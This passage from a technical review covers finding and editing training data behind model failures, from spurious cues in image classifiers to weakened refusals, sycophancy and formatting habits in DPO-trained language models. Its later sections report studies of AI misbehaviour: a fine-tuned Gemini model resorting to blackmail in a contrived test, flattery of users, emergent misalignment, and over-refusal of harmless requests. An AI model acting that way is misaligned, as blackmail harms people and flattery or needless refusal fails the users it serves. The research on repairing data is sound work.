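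On a CelebA task of telling young people from old, D3M raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 75.6% by deleting about 10,000 training images chosen by influence. Balancing the groups would have meant deleting 30,000 images at random, because the training set had 40,000 images from the majority groups and 10,000 from the minority groups. Many of the images with the worst influence scores seem to have had wrong labels, such as "gray hair" on a young person with platinum blond hair. Deleting whole categories with bad average scores, such as young people labelled as having gray hair, raised worst-group accuracy to only 68.4%. The categories were easier to understand, but they probably contained useful images too.

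A variant, Auto-D3M, also removes the need for group labels on the validation set. To look for validation images that depend on unusual training images, it finds the main axis along which the validation images' lists of coefficients differ, then treats the images at one end of that axis as a group.

Since then, much of the research has moved towards concepts that people can read and reject. In related work, *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2026) uses SAE features to choose images that make training faster, rather than to fix a failure.

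### Rejecting concepts and retraining with CBDebug

Enouen and Galhotra worked with concept bottleneck models, which score an image for a list of concepts, such as "hooked beak" or "beach", and then classify it from those scores. A user marks the concepts that should not matter. Their method, CBDebug, deletes these concepts, changes the training data to weaken the correlation between them and the class labels, and retrains the model.

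To change the data, CBDebug makes a copy in which the class labels are shuffled, so the rejected concepts no longer predict them. It trains a small classifier to estimate the probability $\eta$ that a combination of label and concept scores came from the shuffled copy, and gives each real image the weight

$$u = \frac{\eta}{1 - \eta}$$

Images of waterbirds on land are rare in the real data but less rare after shuffling, so they get high weights. In one Waterbirds run, the average weight was 7.1 for waterbirds on land, 2.9 for landbirds on water, 1.1 for landbirds on land and 0.6 for waterbirds on water. Weights calculated the same way from the true backgrounds would be 14.7 for waterbirds on land and 5.2 for landbirds on water, so the concept scores gave these two rare groups roughly half their ideal weight.

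CBDebug also alters low-weight images by mixing in pictures of rejected concepts. For example, it may paste bamboo onto a photo of a waterbird on water, so that bamboo no longer indicates a landbird.

Enouen and Galhotra tested PIP-Net, which uses image patches as concepts, and Post-hoc CBM, which uses short texts. Six computer science graduate students chose which concepts to reject. In a separate experiment with Post-hoc CBM, GPT-3.5 chose them. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, except for ISIC, a collection of skin images, where it gives the AUC multiplied by 100. MetaShift contains images of cats and dogs, and the spurious cue is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors.

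| Dataset | Model | Who rejected concepts | Original | Concepts deleted | Deleted, then ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | PIP-Net | People | 71.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 79.4 |
| MetaShift | PIP-Net | People | 52.4 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 57.3 |
| Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM | People | 25.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 51.9 |
| MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM | People | 84.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 89.3 |
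| Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM | GPT-3.5 | 25.8 | 2.5 | 38.0 | 58.3 |
| MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM | GPT-3.5 | 84.5 | 79.6 | 83.0 | 87.5 |
| CelebA | Post-hoc CBM | GPT-3.5 | 8.7 | 6.5 | 22.2 | 51.3 |
| ISIC | Post-hoc CBM | GPT-3.5 | 39.3 | 41.7 | 37.7 | 58.0 |

Deleting concepts without changing the data often made Post-hoc CBM worse, because the model depended on them. Ordinary retraining let the model substitute other concepts. On Waterbirds, for example, "bamboo" replaced "forest" and "tree" among the five most important concepts for landbirds. After CBDebug, all five concepts described the bird.

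The gains are uneven. On CelebA, average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7% as worst-group accuracy rose, and an AUC of 0.58 on ISIC is still barely better than guessing. On Waterbirds, reweighting the images without altering them did slightly better than the full method. Post-hoc CBM's results on Waterbirds with human feedback varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16 points. Pairs of users agreed on 98% of PIP-Net's Waterbirds concepts but only 51% of Post-hoc CBM's, so part of the variation may come from users rejecting different concepts.

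### Filtering skin images with S²COPE

Some benign lesions in ISIC appear next to coloured calibration patches. A classifier can learn that a patch means "benign", which is dangerous if a malignant lesion appears with one. *S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) looked for this cue by having a vision-language model describe the images.

The researchers first trained the model to write more distinctive descriptions. The model wrote 16 descriptions of each photo in a set of unlabelled nature photos, and CLIP scored how much better each description matched its own photo than other photos. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the higher-scoring descriptions. When they applied the model to 29,967 skin images without further training, its concepts included "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch".

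They grouped similar concepts and kept the ten groups that best predicted whether an image came from the collection with patches. They scored each training image by its strongest match to any of these groups and removed the 6,463 images above a threshold. This detected patches with 95.5% precision and 83.4% recall, so about 300 of the removed images had no patch, and about 1,200 images with patches remained in the data.

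They then trained a new linear classifier on the concept scores and tested it by inserting patches into images of malignant lesions that it had classified correctly. The patches changed its prediction to "benign" in 59.9% of cases, down from 74.9% before filtering.

A 15-point reduction is useful, but the patches still fooled the classifier most of the time. Xiang and colleagues did not compare the filter with removing the same number of images at random or with selecting images by the classifier's errors. They also chose the ten concept groups using labels that marked which images came from the collection with patches. A developer who had those labels for every training image could delete that collection without using the filter. The filter would be more valuable if a small labelled sample were enough to choose the concept groups, but they did not test this.

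### Comparisons with retraining on mistakes

The usual behavioural baseline in vision is *Just Train Twice* (2021), or JTT. It trains an ordinary classifier, finds the training images the classifier gets wrong, and gives them more weight when training a second classifier. If the first classifier relies on the background, its mistakes should include many waterbirds on land. JTT needs no group labels for the training images, but developers normally use group labels on a validation set to choose its settings.

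Jain and colleagues compared it with D3M on the same benchmarks. These are worst-group accuracies in percent:

| Method | Group labels needed for selection or tuning | CelebA age | CelebA hair | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 |
| Auto-D3M | None | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 |
| JTT | Validation | 61.0 | 81.6 | 63.6 |
| D3M | Validation | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 |
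| Retrain final layer on balanced validation images | Validation | 70.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| Delete images until groups are equal | Training and validation | 68.5 | 88.3 | 85.5 |

D3M beat JTT by 8 to 24 points using the same kind of labels, and Auto-D3M beat JTT without those labels. But D3M required training 100 models, each on half of the data, which takes about as much compute as 50 full training runs. JTT needs two runs plus any tuning. Retraining the final layer on balanced images did even better on Waterbirds, and it doesn't use influence estimates.

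JTT did even worse in Enouen and Galhotra's comparison, which used PIP-Net and chose JTT's settings without group labels. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 71.7%, about the same as the original model's 71.9%, while CBDebug reached 79.4%. *Learning from Failure*, a related method that trains a deliberately biased classifier and uses its mistakes, reached 75.4%. On MetaShift, CBDebug scored 57.3% and *Learning from Failure* 56.0%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. A person had also specified which cues CBDebug should ignore, information the other two methods lacked.

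Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler error-based method on ImageNet, retraining the final layer on 100 misclassified images per class. This narrowed the gap between images with and without the cue much less than their ranking did, and reduced overall accuracy more. They suggest that many errors have other causes, such as wrong labels, so misclassified images are a noisy sample of the failure. However, they measured the gap with the same features their own method used to select images, which gave that method an advantage.

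The direction method has something in common with both approaches, since it learns from mistakes but selects images by the pattern those mistakes share. On the CelebA age task, it found the rare groups more reliably than selecting images on which a partly trained classifier had low confidence, a signal similar to JTT's. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' explanation that looking for a common pattern discards errors unrelated to the cue.

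In each comparison, the researchers who proposed the new method also ran the baseline. JTT's results depend heavily on its settings, so its Waterbirds scores might have been higher with careful tuning. Error-based methods have also improved. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) trained the main network on one part of the data and the final layer on another, and reported consistently better results than JTT when group labels were available for at least the validation set. None of the comparisons above included that method.

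### Whether the cue remains detectable

A classifier can stop using a background without losing the information about it. The information must have remained in the experiments with the ImageNet ranking, S²COPE's skin classifier and CBDebug with Post-hoc CBM, because the researchers changed only the final layer. The earlier layers were identical before and after retraining, so a probe on them would have worked equally well.

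It is an open question whether methods that update the whole network remove the background from its activations or only stop the network from relying on it. Enouen and Galhotra examined which concepts PIP-Net used after retraining on Waterbirds, and found that two bamboo concepts had dropped out of the six most active. This shows that the model relied on different concepts, but Enouen and Galhotra did not train a new probe to test whether the background could still be read from its activations. Worst-group accuracy, the measure used for D3M, can't distinguish the two cases either, because it is high in both.

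### From small classifiers to vision-language models

Vision-language models make similar mistakes. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the example of a sunny scene where a person holding an umbrella might lead a model to answer that it is raining. They built a test of such cases from 11,225 image questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o and human reviewers picked out errors that seemed to come from a misleading cue. The researchers then generated pairs of scenes with and without the cue, and kept 124 cases in which at least one model did much worse when the cue was present. On the original images, all 15 models they tested scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing.

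They then fine-tuned two models on generated images containing some of the cues and tested them on original images with other cues. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, unseen cues | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, ordinary questions | Llama 3.2 11B, unseen cues | Llama 3.2 11B, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 35.2 | 81.2 | 41.6 | 73.4 |
| Images with misleading cues | 78.4 | 67.2 | 80.0 | 56.8 |
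| Those images plus ordinary ones | 64.8 | 74.5 | 71.2 | 64.7 |

The models also improved on cues they had not seen in fine-tuning, but their accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 14 to 17 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models depend on such shortcuts for much of their normal performance. Fine-tuning may instead have taught them to avoid the most obvious answer, which would help on these test questions and hurt on ordinary ones. Mixing in ordinary images reduced both the damage and the improvement.

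This work selected images by errors and human review, without using the models' internals, so it doesn't show whether features would have chosen better data. The feature-based results above came from classifiers with fixed labels, which make it possible to rank all the otter images by how much water they show. A vision-language model answers open-ended questions, and its developers can't label every cue in billions of web images. Training 100 copies of it to estimate influence, as D3M does, would also be impractical. S²COPE shows that a vision-language model can help find a cue, but the model it repaired was a linear classifier.

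## Removing, relabelling, rewriting or adding the selected examples

After ranking the training examples, a developer has to decide what to do with the ones at the top. Deleting them is the simplest option, but it can fail even when the ranking is right, and rewriting them sometimes works instead.

| Edit | Suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drop examples | A failure that identifiable examples teach | Loses whatever else they taught |
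| Drop a whole source | A failure that comes almost entirely from one source | Loses the source's useful examples too |
| Lower an example's weight | Examples that teach good and bad things together | Another setting to tune |
| Drop single tokens | A habit confined to a few words or symbols | Requires a detector that is accurate on single tokens |
| Swap preference labels | Pairs whose rejected response is good | Teaches any flaws of the rejected response |
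| Rewrite the response | Prompts for which the right behaviour is clear | Someone has to write good responses |
| Add corrective examples | Data that rarely show the right behaviour | Can harm performance on ordinary tasks |

### Dropping examples or whole sources

Bhalla and colleagues had traced weakened refusals to preference data, and they tested deleting examples as a fix. They computed a refusal direction from each SFT model by comparing its activations on harmful and harmless prompts, then scored each response by its highest projection onto this direction at any token. They dropped the 5% of pairs in which the rejected response scored furthest above the preferred one, because these pairs most strongly reward complying over refusing.

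The table compares this with reward shaping, which keeps every pair but changes how much each one counts. Accuracy is an average over 17 tests, mostly of reasoning and mathematics. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Model | SFT | DPO | DPO, 5% of pairs dropped | DPO, reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 | 21.7 | 15.6 | 4.0 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 12.0 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
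| | OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0 | 14.3 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| | Tulu 3 70B | 7.4 | 19.7 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Harmless requests answered | Llama 3.1 8B | 88.8 | 98.8 | 96.0 | 84.4 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 89.6 | 98.0 | 93.2 | 80.4 |
| | OLMo 3.1 32B | 90.0 | 100.0 | 97.6 | 96.4 |
| | Tulu 3 70B | 88.4 | 97.6 | 94.0 | 85.6 |
| Accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | 40.4 | 43.4 | 42.9 | 42.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 54.1 | 62.9 | 63.3 | 64.0 |
| | OLMo 3.1 32B | 58.8 | 69.8 | 68.8 | 68.9 |
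| | Tulu 3 70B | 50.7 | 62.3 | 62.2 | 63.1 |

Dropping 5% of the pairs preserved nearly all of DPO's accuracy gain. In all four models, it also made harmful responses rarer than before DPO, though only by 0.1 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing data can have this effect because many of the remaining pairs reward refusal, and the deleted pairs no longer offset them. However, the share of harmless requests that the models answered fell by 2 to 5 percentage points.

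The comparison has two weaknesses. It includes no run with 5% of pairs deleted at random, and for the two smaller models the researchers reported the best of several settings. Even so, the drop in harmful responses is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it.

Dropping a whole source, which Goodfire also tried on OLMo 2, requires only an average score for each source. It makes sense when one source contains most of the high-scoring examples and the model can learn nearly everything in that source from the others. Otherwise, it discards many good examples to remove a few bad ones.

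### Changing how much an example counts

Reward shaping adds a correction to the DPO loss. Let $c(y)$ be the refusal score of response $y$, rescaled so that scores have a standard deviation of 1. The loss for a pair becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,] + \lambda\,[\,c(y_w) - c(y_l)\,]\big)$$

The pair's pull on the model is proportional to $\sigma(-z)$, where $z$ is everything inside the outer brackets. At the start of training both $s$ terms are zero, so $\sigma(-z)$ is 0.5 for an uncorrected pair.

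Suppose $\lambda = -2$. If the preferred response complies and scores 1 lower for refusal than the rejected response, then $z = 2$ and the pull falls to 0.12. If the preferred response refuses and scores 1 higher, then $z = -2$ and the pull rises to 0.88. The correction therefore weakens pairs that reward compliance and strengthens pairs that reward refusal, more strongly when the scores differ more.

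This explains why reward shaping reduced harmful responses more than deletion did, and why it can make a model too cautious. OLMo 3 7B went from answering 98% of harmless requests to 80%. Bhalla and colleagues favour reward shaping because a developer can set the balance between safety and helpfulness by adjusting $\lambda$. Deletion looks like the better choice in this table for a developer who wants to undo the damage from DPO without making the model more cautious overall.

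Reweighting examples in SFT has worked less well. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* used influence functions to find the examples that most affected whether a model admits it can't answer a question. Doubling the weight of these examples or deleting them (2.5% of the data in each case) had unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Other weights did not produce a steady relationship between weight and behaviour either.

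### Dropping single tokens

A long response may be good except for a few words. Token filtering drops those words from the training signal and keeps the rest. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the filtered version leaves out the selected set $T$:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;\rightarrow\; \sum_{t \notin T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This works if the terms in $T$ account for most of the unwanted training signal. An em dash is a single symbol, so dropping it removes most of what the model would learn about em dashes from the response. But cheerfulness affects word choice, punctuation and what the response mentions. A filter that removes only the most cheerful words leaves the response fairly cheerful, and one strict enough to remove the trait would leave little to learn from.

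Bhalla and colleagues saw this difference when they planted five traits in Llama 3.1 8B: goblins, cheerfulness, formality, conflict avoidance and overconfidence. For each trait they rewrote 87,000 SFT responses and created 13,680 preference pairs, about 5% of each dataset. They had to change the SFT data as well because DPO can't easily strengthen a behaviour that the model almost never shows. They then repeated DPO on the altered data with one of four countermeasures:

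- token filtering;
- reward shaping;
- steering during training, which adds the trait's direction to the activations while the model learns and stops afterwards;
- inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction asking for the trait to the training prompts and leaves it out when people use the model. For goblins, the instruction asked for the word three to six times per response.

Steering and inoculation supply the trait from outside, so the model can fit the training data without learning the trait as a general behaviour. All four methods reduced the planted traits, but token filtering was less reliable than the others for every trait except the goblins trait, which depends on one word. The experiments did not include deleting whole examples, because deleting all the planted ones would restore the original dataset.

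The ranking of methods changed when they tried to reverse habits that the model had actually learned from Dolci. They targeted bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes one at a time, and counted each by searching the model's responses for its symbols. On their scale, 0% means the model used a format as often as after ordinary DPO, and 100% means its use returned to the SFT rate. Token filtering and reward shaping came closest to 100% most consistently, generally with little loss of accuracy. Steering, inoculation and dropping whole examples did less well.

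The choice of detector mattered a lot. On test responses written for the purpose, a difference-in-means direction detected em-dash tokens with an AUC of 0.95, but its best F1 score was 0.41. F1 combines the share of flagged tokens that are correct with the share of target tokens found, and 1 is perfect. Most tokens aren't em dashes, so even a low false-alarm rate leads to many wrong deletions. A probe that also uses the earlier tokens reached an F1 of 1.00.

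The linear probes detected formats accurately, and their negative training examples included one other format, but related formats still changed together. A developer who wants to remove only bold text probably needs negative examples that include every other format.

Token filtering can also limit what a model knows. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used SAEs to help label tokens related to unwanted capabilities. Their filtered models learned to refuse better than an unfiltered model did, even though they lacked knowledge that might help them recognise dangerous requests. By contrast, in earlier research on toxic text, models that saw less of it produced less of it but were harder to train to handle toxic requests well. Rathi and Radford also warn that a model may learn from just a few mislabelled examples, so a filter that misses a small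 share of the relevant tokens may not be enough.

### Failures that persisted

The narrow failures that Bhalla and colleagues had found in Dolci were much harder to remove. One was an increased ability to identify a well-known AI benchmark from a description that leaves out its name, which could make test results less trustworthy. The table shows the best result for each failure on 100 prompts, with lower numbers being better.

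| Failure | SFT | DPO | Best edit | Share of DPO's increase removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented links (number) | 37 | 412 | 354, dropping pairs with links in the preferred response | 15% |
| Praise for nonsense physics (1–7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80, reward shaping | 44% |
| Fan fiction about dying fish (1–7) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83, dropping pairs by keyword | 7% |
| Benchmarks identified (share) | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.23, reward shaping | 12% |

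Only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant, and it required dropping 9,732 pairs, or 3.75% of the dataset. For fan fiction, dropping the whole group of prompts that the SAE analysis found left the score slightly higher than making no edit.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that these failures combine several concepts. Flattery about physics, for example, overlaps with politeness and with flattery on other subjects, so other pairs can teach some of it. The fan fiction has a more specific explanation. The SFT data contained a much larger group of similar stories, so the model had already learned to write them, and other pairs in the DPO data could elicit that behavior. In that case, the developer should edit the SFT data too.

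The physics prompts were also too few to affect the overall training signal much. Goodfire expects that fixing the links will require rewriting the data or a different kind of training, and lists targeted rewriting as a priority for future research.

### Swapping labels and rewriting responses

Swapping the labels of a preference pair is a stronger edit than dropping the pair. At the start of DPO, dropping a pair removes its gradient, while swapping its labels reverses that gradient. Swapping 1,000 pairs should therefore have about the same initial effect as dropping 2,000 similar ones, and it keeps the dataset the same size. Goodfire used swapping in some of its OLMo 2 runs. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva et al., 2025) used SAE features to guide relabelling.

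Swapping the labels is risky because the rejected response may be bad for other reasons. In one Dolci pair, a user complains that nobody will explain what a photon is. The preferred response first calls the user's concern "profoundly valid" and then promises a clear definition. The rejected response defines a photon in one sentence, then praises its own accuracy and concision for a paragraph. Swapping these labels would discourage the model from flattering the user but encourage it to praise itself. Cutting the flattery from the preferred response would be better.

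Rewriting is also the most promising option when deletion has no effect. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* compared deleting and rewriting the same influential examples in four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The question in one example is whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the original response gives vague comparisons. The researchers kept the question and replaced the response with an admission that the model can't answer reliably.

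Rewriting 2.5% of the SFT data in this way consistently made the models more willing to admit they couldn't answer, while rewriting the responses to do the opposite made the models less willing. Both effects were much larger than those of rewriting random examples, and the improvement was greatest for the kinds of question used to compute influence. The researchers found no substantial evidence of general damage to the models.

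They also tried selecting examples with a feature, a direction that represents unanswerable questions. This worked about as well as influence for making the model overconfident, but much less well for making it more cautious, probably because many of the highest-scoring examples already admitted ignorance and rewriting them changed little. A developer who wants to teach a missing behaviour should therefore look for examples whose prompts call for it but whose responses lack it. Scoring the prompt and the response separately could help find them, though they did not test this.

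The results for safety were more mixed. In OLMo 2 7B, rewriting the selected examples as refusals raised the score on one set of harmful requests from 0.79 to 0.88, compared with 0.80 for random examples. Deleting the selected examples gave 0.78. But rewriting them as refusals also lowered the score on XSTest, a test for needless refusals, from 0.52 to 0.25. The paper attributes this drop to excessive caution, which seems plausible, but that can't explain why the score fell just as far when the researchers rewrote the same examples to encourage compliance.

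A 2026 experiment by Google DeepMind's interpretability team shows even more clearly that deleting and rewriting can have different effects. The team trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data. When a newer Gemini model had written the responses, the trained model picked up two of the newer model's faults. It doubted that documents dated 2026 were from 2026 and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Training on the original OLMo responses, which other models had written, did not have this effect.

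The team then looked for the responses that caused each fault. For date confusion, it selected 734 prompts on which either set of responses mentioned a date. Using the OLMo responses for these prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed the confusion, and doing the reverse produced it. Swapping the responses to 540 prompts with roleplay had the same effect on blackmail. But dropping the selected prompts from the Gemini data had almost no effect on either fault.

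The researchers suggest that when the clearest examples are removed, the model learns the same behaviour from milder ones elsewhere in the data. Alternatively, the model may infer from the rest of the data what kind of assistant it should be, and behave accordingly. A replacement response prevents both by showing the model what to do on these prompts. Blackmail also seemed to have many sources. Using Gemini's responses for just 89 prompts that involved refusals increased it.

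The team found these prompts by having a language model read the responses, without using features. The experiment therefore supports rewriting but not any particular way of choosing what to rewrite. It also suggests that the selected examples may be relevant even if deleting them doesn't fix the failure. A developer should therefore replace the responses in the top-ranked examples and retrain once more before abandoning a ranking.

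### Adding corrective examples

Adding good examples may not require ranking them. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI found that training a misaligned model on a few hundred benign examples restored its alignment. If this worked for every failure, there would be little reason to search hundreds of thousands of training examples for the cause.

Emergent misalignment may be unusually easy to reverse, though. It is a broad change of character that comes from narrow data, so good behaviour on almost any subject counts as evidence against it. In Dolci, by contrast, the pairs that mention passing gas make up 0.1% of the dataset, and the roughly 260,000 other pairs did not stop DPO from strengthening the habit. A few hundred more benign examples on unrelated subjects would probably not help. Corrective examples for a failure like this need to resemble the prompts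 that trigger it, as the replaced responses did in Google DeepMind's experiment.

Features could help most with writing corrective examples. They can reveal a failure that nobody thought to test for and point to the kind of prompt that needs a better response. A developer can then write examples for those prompts and leave the rest of the data alone. But once someone has described the failure, a keyword search or a language model may find the relevant prompts just as well. No experiment has yet compared corrective examples chosen by features with the same number chosen by description.

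Finding the cause also helps with later models. Corrective training repairs only one model, so a developer who trains the next one on the uncorrected dataset will have to repair that one too. This is a practical concern because Bhalla and colleagues saw training on Dolci weaken refusals in models from two families.

Corrective data made the vision-language models described earlier less accurate on ordinary questions. In Kaczér and colleagues' tests, safe data did not fully prevent emergent misalignment without also reducing what the model learned from the narrow examples. A developer should therefore test whether the corrected model still has the skill that the original data was meant to teach.

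### Choosing how many examples to edit

A threshold that works well on a test set can be far too loose for a training set, because bad examples are much rarer there. Suppose 780 of 260,000 pairs (0.3%) are bad, and a probe flags 90% of the bad pairs and 1% of the good ones. It will flag 702 bad pairs and about 2,600 good ones, so nearly four fifths of the flagged pairs will be good. On a balanced test set, about 99% of the pairs flagged by the same probe would be bad.

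Dropping wrongly flagged pairs does little harm, since 2,600 pairs are 1% of the dataset. Swapping or rewriting them does more damage because it teaches the model something wrong. Reading a random sample from several parts of the ranking shows roughly where good examples begin to outnumber bad ones. This works only for failures that are visible in the text.

The more reliable method is to retrain with several cut-offs. Bhalla and colleagues tried dropping 1%, 3% and 5% of pairs for the two smaller models, and 5% gave the best result for both. That was the largest cut-off they tried, so the best one may be higher. A developer should keep raising the cut-off until the failure rate stops falling or the damage becomes unacceptable, comparing each step with random deletion.

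Average accuracy is a poor way to detect over-correction. With reward shaping, OLMo 3 7B was slightly more accurate than after ordinary DPO, but it had begun to refuse almost a fifth of harmless requests. Tests need to include cases that resemble the failure but where the behaviour is appropriate. A safety fix, for example, needs to be tested on harmless requests that sound dangerous, and a flattery fix on work that deserves praise. For a formatting fix, a sign of over-correction is that the model uses the format less than it did before the training stage that caused the problem.

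Sometimes a stronger edit damages the model without reducing the failure. When Bhalla and colleagues used reward shaping against general sycophancy, strengthening the shaping lowered accuracy while sycophancy stayed near its SFT level. The SFT model was already highly sycophantic, and the preference data contained few clear examples of sycophancy beyond the physics prompts. In such cases, developers should edit an earlier stage of training or add examples of the right behaviour.

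## Comparing feature-based selection with selection by behaviour

Developers who can describe a failure can ask a language model to find training examples that show it. A probe or an influence score takes more work to set up, so it is worth using only if retraining on the data it selects gives a better model. For image classifiers, retraining on data selected by such methods mostly works better than retraining on the classifier's mistakes. For language models, a probe did best in one direct comparison and a language-model judge did best in another.

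### What a fair comparison needs

The developer should rank the same pool of examples with each method, edit the same number from each ranking, and retrain from the same checkpoint. Checking which method is better at spotting bad examples isn't enough, because a classifier can recognise every bad example and still give little indication of which ones teach the model most. Paulo and colleagues trained a model on equal amounts of good and bad advice, then filtered the data with either influence scores or WildGuard, a ready-made harm classifier. WildGuard separated the bad advice from the good almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for influence, but after retraining, influence proved at least as good a filter.

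Random deletion is an essential baseline because a smaller dataset can weaken a failure by itself. Training is also noisy, so one run per method can be misleading. Paulo and colleagues trained on each filtered dataset 12 times, with four random initialisations and three orderings of the data. Removing a fifth of the data changed the misalignment rate by 5 to 10 percentage points, a difference that one unusual run could hide.

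The prompts for the final test should not be used to build the probe, choose its layer or tune the judge's instructions. Paulo and colleagues computed influence from the same questions they used for testing. To check whether this mattered, they repeated the analysis with half of the questions, tested on all of them, and got much the same results.

A fair comparison takes as much care with the judge as with the probe. The judge needs a description of the failure and a model that can apply it, because almost any method looks good next to a weak judge. The resources counted for the probe should include the examples used to build it.

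### The OLMo 2 study

Goodfire's study of OLMo 2 meets many of these conditions. The failure arose in ordinary training, every method ranked the same 378,000 preference pairs, and Goodfire reran DPO from the SFT model on each edited dataset. It also tested random deletion and compared its probe with a judge and a gradient method.

The judge, GPT-5-mini, gave each response a toxicity score from 0 to 100. Goodfire ranked the pairs by how much more toxic the preferred response was than the rejected one.

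The gradient method adapted LESS to preference data. Goodfire trained a small set of extra weights on 5% of the pairs, then computed the gradient of the DPO loss for every pair with respect to those weights. A pair ranked high if its gradient pointed the same way as the gradients of 150 constructed pairs in which the preferred response was harmful. The constructed pairs used the same 150 prompts as the probe.

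Removing the 30,000 pairs the probe ranked highest, about 8% of the dataset, cut harmful responses by 63% compared with retraining on all the data. The judge and the gradient method reduced them by less, but Goodfire plots those results without stating percentages, so the size of the difference is unclear. With the smallest edit, both of these methods reduced harmful responses more than the probe did.

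Swapping the labels of the probe's top 30,000 pairs cut harmful responses by 78% but slightly lowered the model's score on a maths test. Goodfire reports in its main text that filtering did not increase needless refusals, but its appendix shows a slight increase after both filtering and swapping.

The largest reduction, 84%, came from dropping data by source. Goodfire calculated what share of each model's preferred responses were among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs, for all 20 language models that wrote the responses. It then dropped every pair containing a response from any of the four models with the highest shares. If all 20 models had contributed equally, this would remove about 37% of the dataset, or 140,000 pairs, so the 84% isn't comparable with the 63% from removing 30,000 pairs.

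Each ranking method selected a different set of four models. The most effective set came from a variant of the probe that compared each pair with all 150 examples separately and kept the closest match, instead of averaging the examples into one direction. The failure may take several forms that averaging obscures.

### What the probe really cost

Scoring the dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the judge. Goodfire describes the probe as ten times cheaper than the other methods "once trained", so the comparison excludes the cost of training it.

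To find the 150 prompts, Goodfire had GPT-5-mini score about 3.2 million answers for toxicity. Using the judge to rank the dataset took only 756,000 scores, one for each response. At the same price per score, the 3.2 million scores needed to build the probe would have cost about $2,100. On that assumption, the probe would be less expensive only for datasets of more than about 1.7 million pairs.

The true break-even point is probably lower. Many of the answers were short refusals, which cost less to score, and a useful probe may need far fewer examples. The gradient method also used the 150 prompts, so its $320 leaves out the same expense. With any of these methods, retraining can cost more than scoring, as it did in Rosser and Lee's experiments.

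### How far the OLMo 2 result goes

The judge's one-sentence instruction was to score toxicity, and it did not mention the formatting instructions that trigger the failure. Goodfire also tried a longer instruction that covered both toxicity and instruction-following and gave worked examples. This did not significantly improve the results, so the judge's lack of detailed instructions probably doesn't explain why the probe outperformed it.

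But both versions scored each response by itself. Goodfire did not try showing a judge both responses together and asking whether the pair would teach the failure. GPT-5-mini was also a small model even when OpenAI released it in 2025, and much stronger judges are now available.

Tied scores may explain why the judge did well on small edits and worse on large ones. In a general preference dataset, most pairs probably contain no toxic response, and the judge would give both responses similar low scores. If only 15,000 pairs differed clearly in toxicity, the other 15,000 of the judge's top 30,000 would be close to a random sample, whereas the probe could still rank the remaining pairs. Ties can't be the whole explanation, because the gradient method also led on the smallest edit and its scores have few ties.

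The study also doesn't cleanly compare a model's internals with its behaviour, because GPT-5-mini's toxicity scores determined which prompts went into the probe, which then turned those behavioural labels into a ranking of the training data. GPT-5-mini also judged the retrained models, which, if anything, should have favoured the ranking based on its own scores.

The result covers one failure in one dataset. Santiago Aranguri, one of the two authors, works at Goodfire, which Ai2 describes as an interpretability research company, so Goodfire has a commercial interest in the outcome. An independent replication would be valuable, and other groups could attempt one because the dataset, model checkpoints and test prompts are public.

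### Data that passes a behavioural filter

Anthropic used persona vectors to select real conversations that strengthened a trait in models trained on them, even after a language model had filtered out conversations that openly showed the trait. However, the language model was only asked to find conversations that showed the trait. If asked to find conversations that would teach it, the language model might have found many of those selected with persona vectors. Anthropic also trained models on the selected conversations alone, which shows that these conversations can teach the trait, but not that removing them from a much larger dataset would prevent models from learning it.

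Selecting by visible behaviour also works poorly when every example looks bad, as in Paulo and colleagues' dataset of wrong career advice. Using influence scores to remove a fifth of the dataset moved the misalignment rate from about 45% to either 40% or almost 55%, depending on which fifth was removed. Removing the fifth that WildGuard rated most harmful did not significantly change the rate, and removing the fifth it rated least harmful raised it to only about 47%.

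WildGuard's scores were still informative. When Paulo and colleagues trained models on successive tenths of the data, the tenths with higher harmfulness scores generally produced more misalignment, although the differences were mostly smaller than with influence scores. They think a better harmfulness score may be possible, since nobody had calibrated WildGuard's probabilities for this task. Their method used gradients rather than features, so their results support using model internals in general more than they support using probes.

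Influence scores worked best for filtering the data of the model that produced them, and only partly carried over to other models. A developer would ideally recompute them for each new model, while a judge needs to label the data only once.

### Tracing failures from outputs alone

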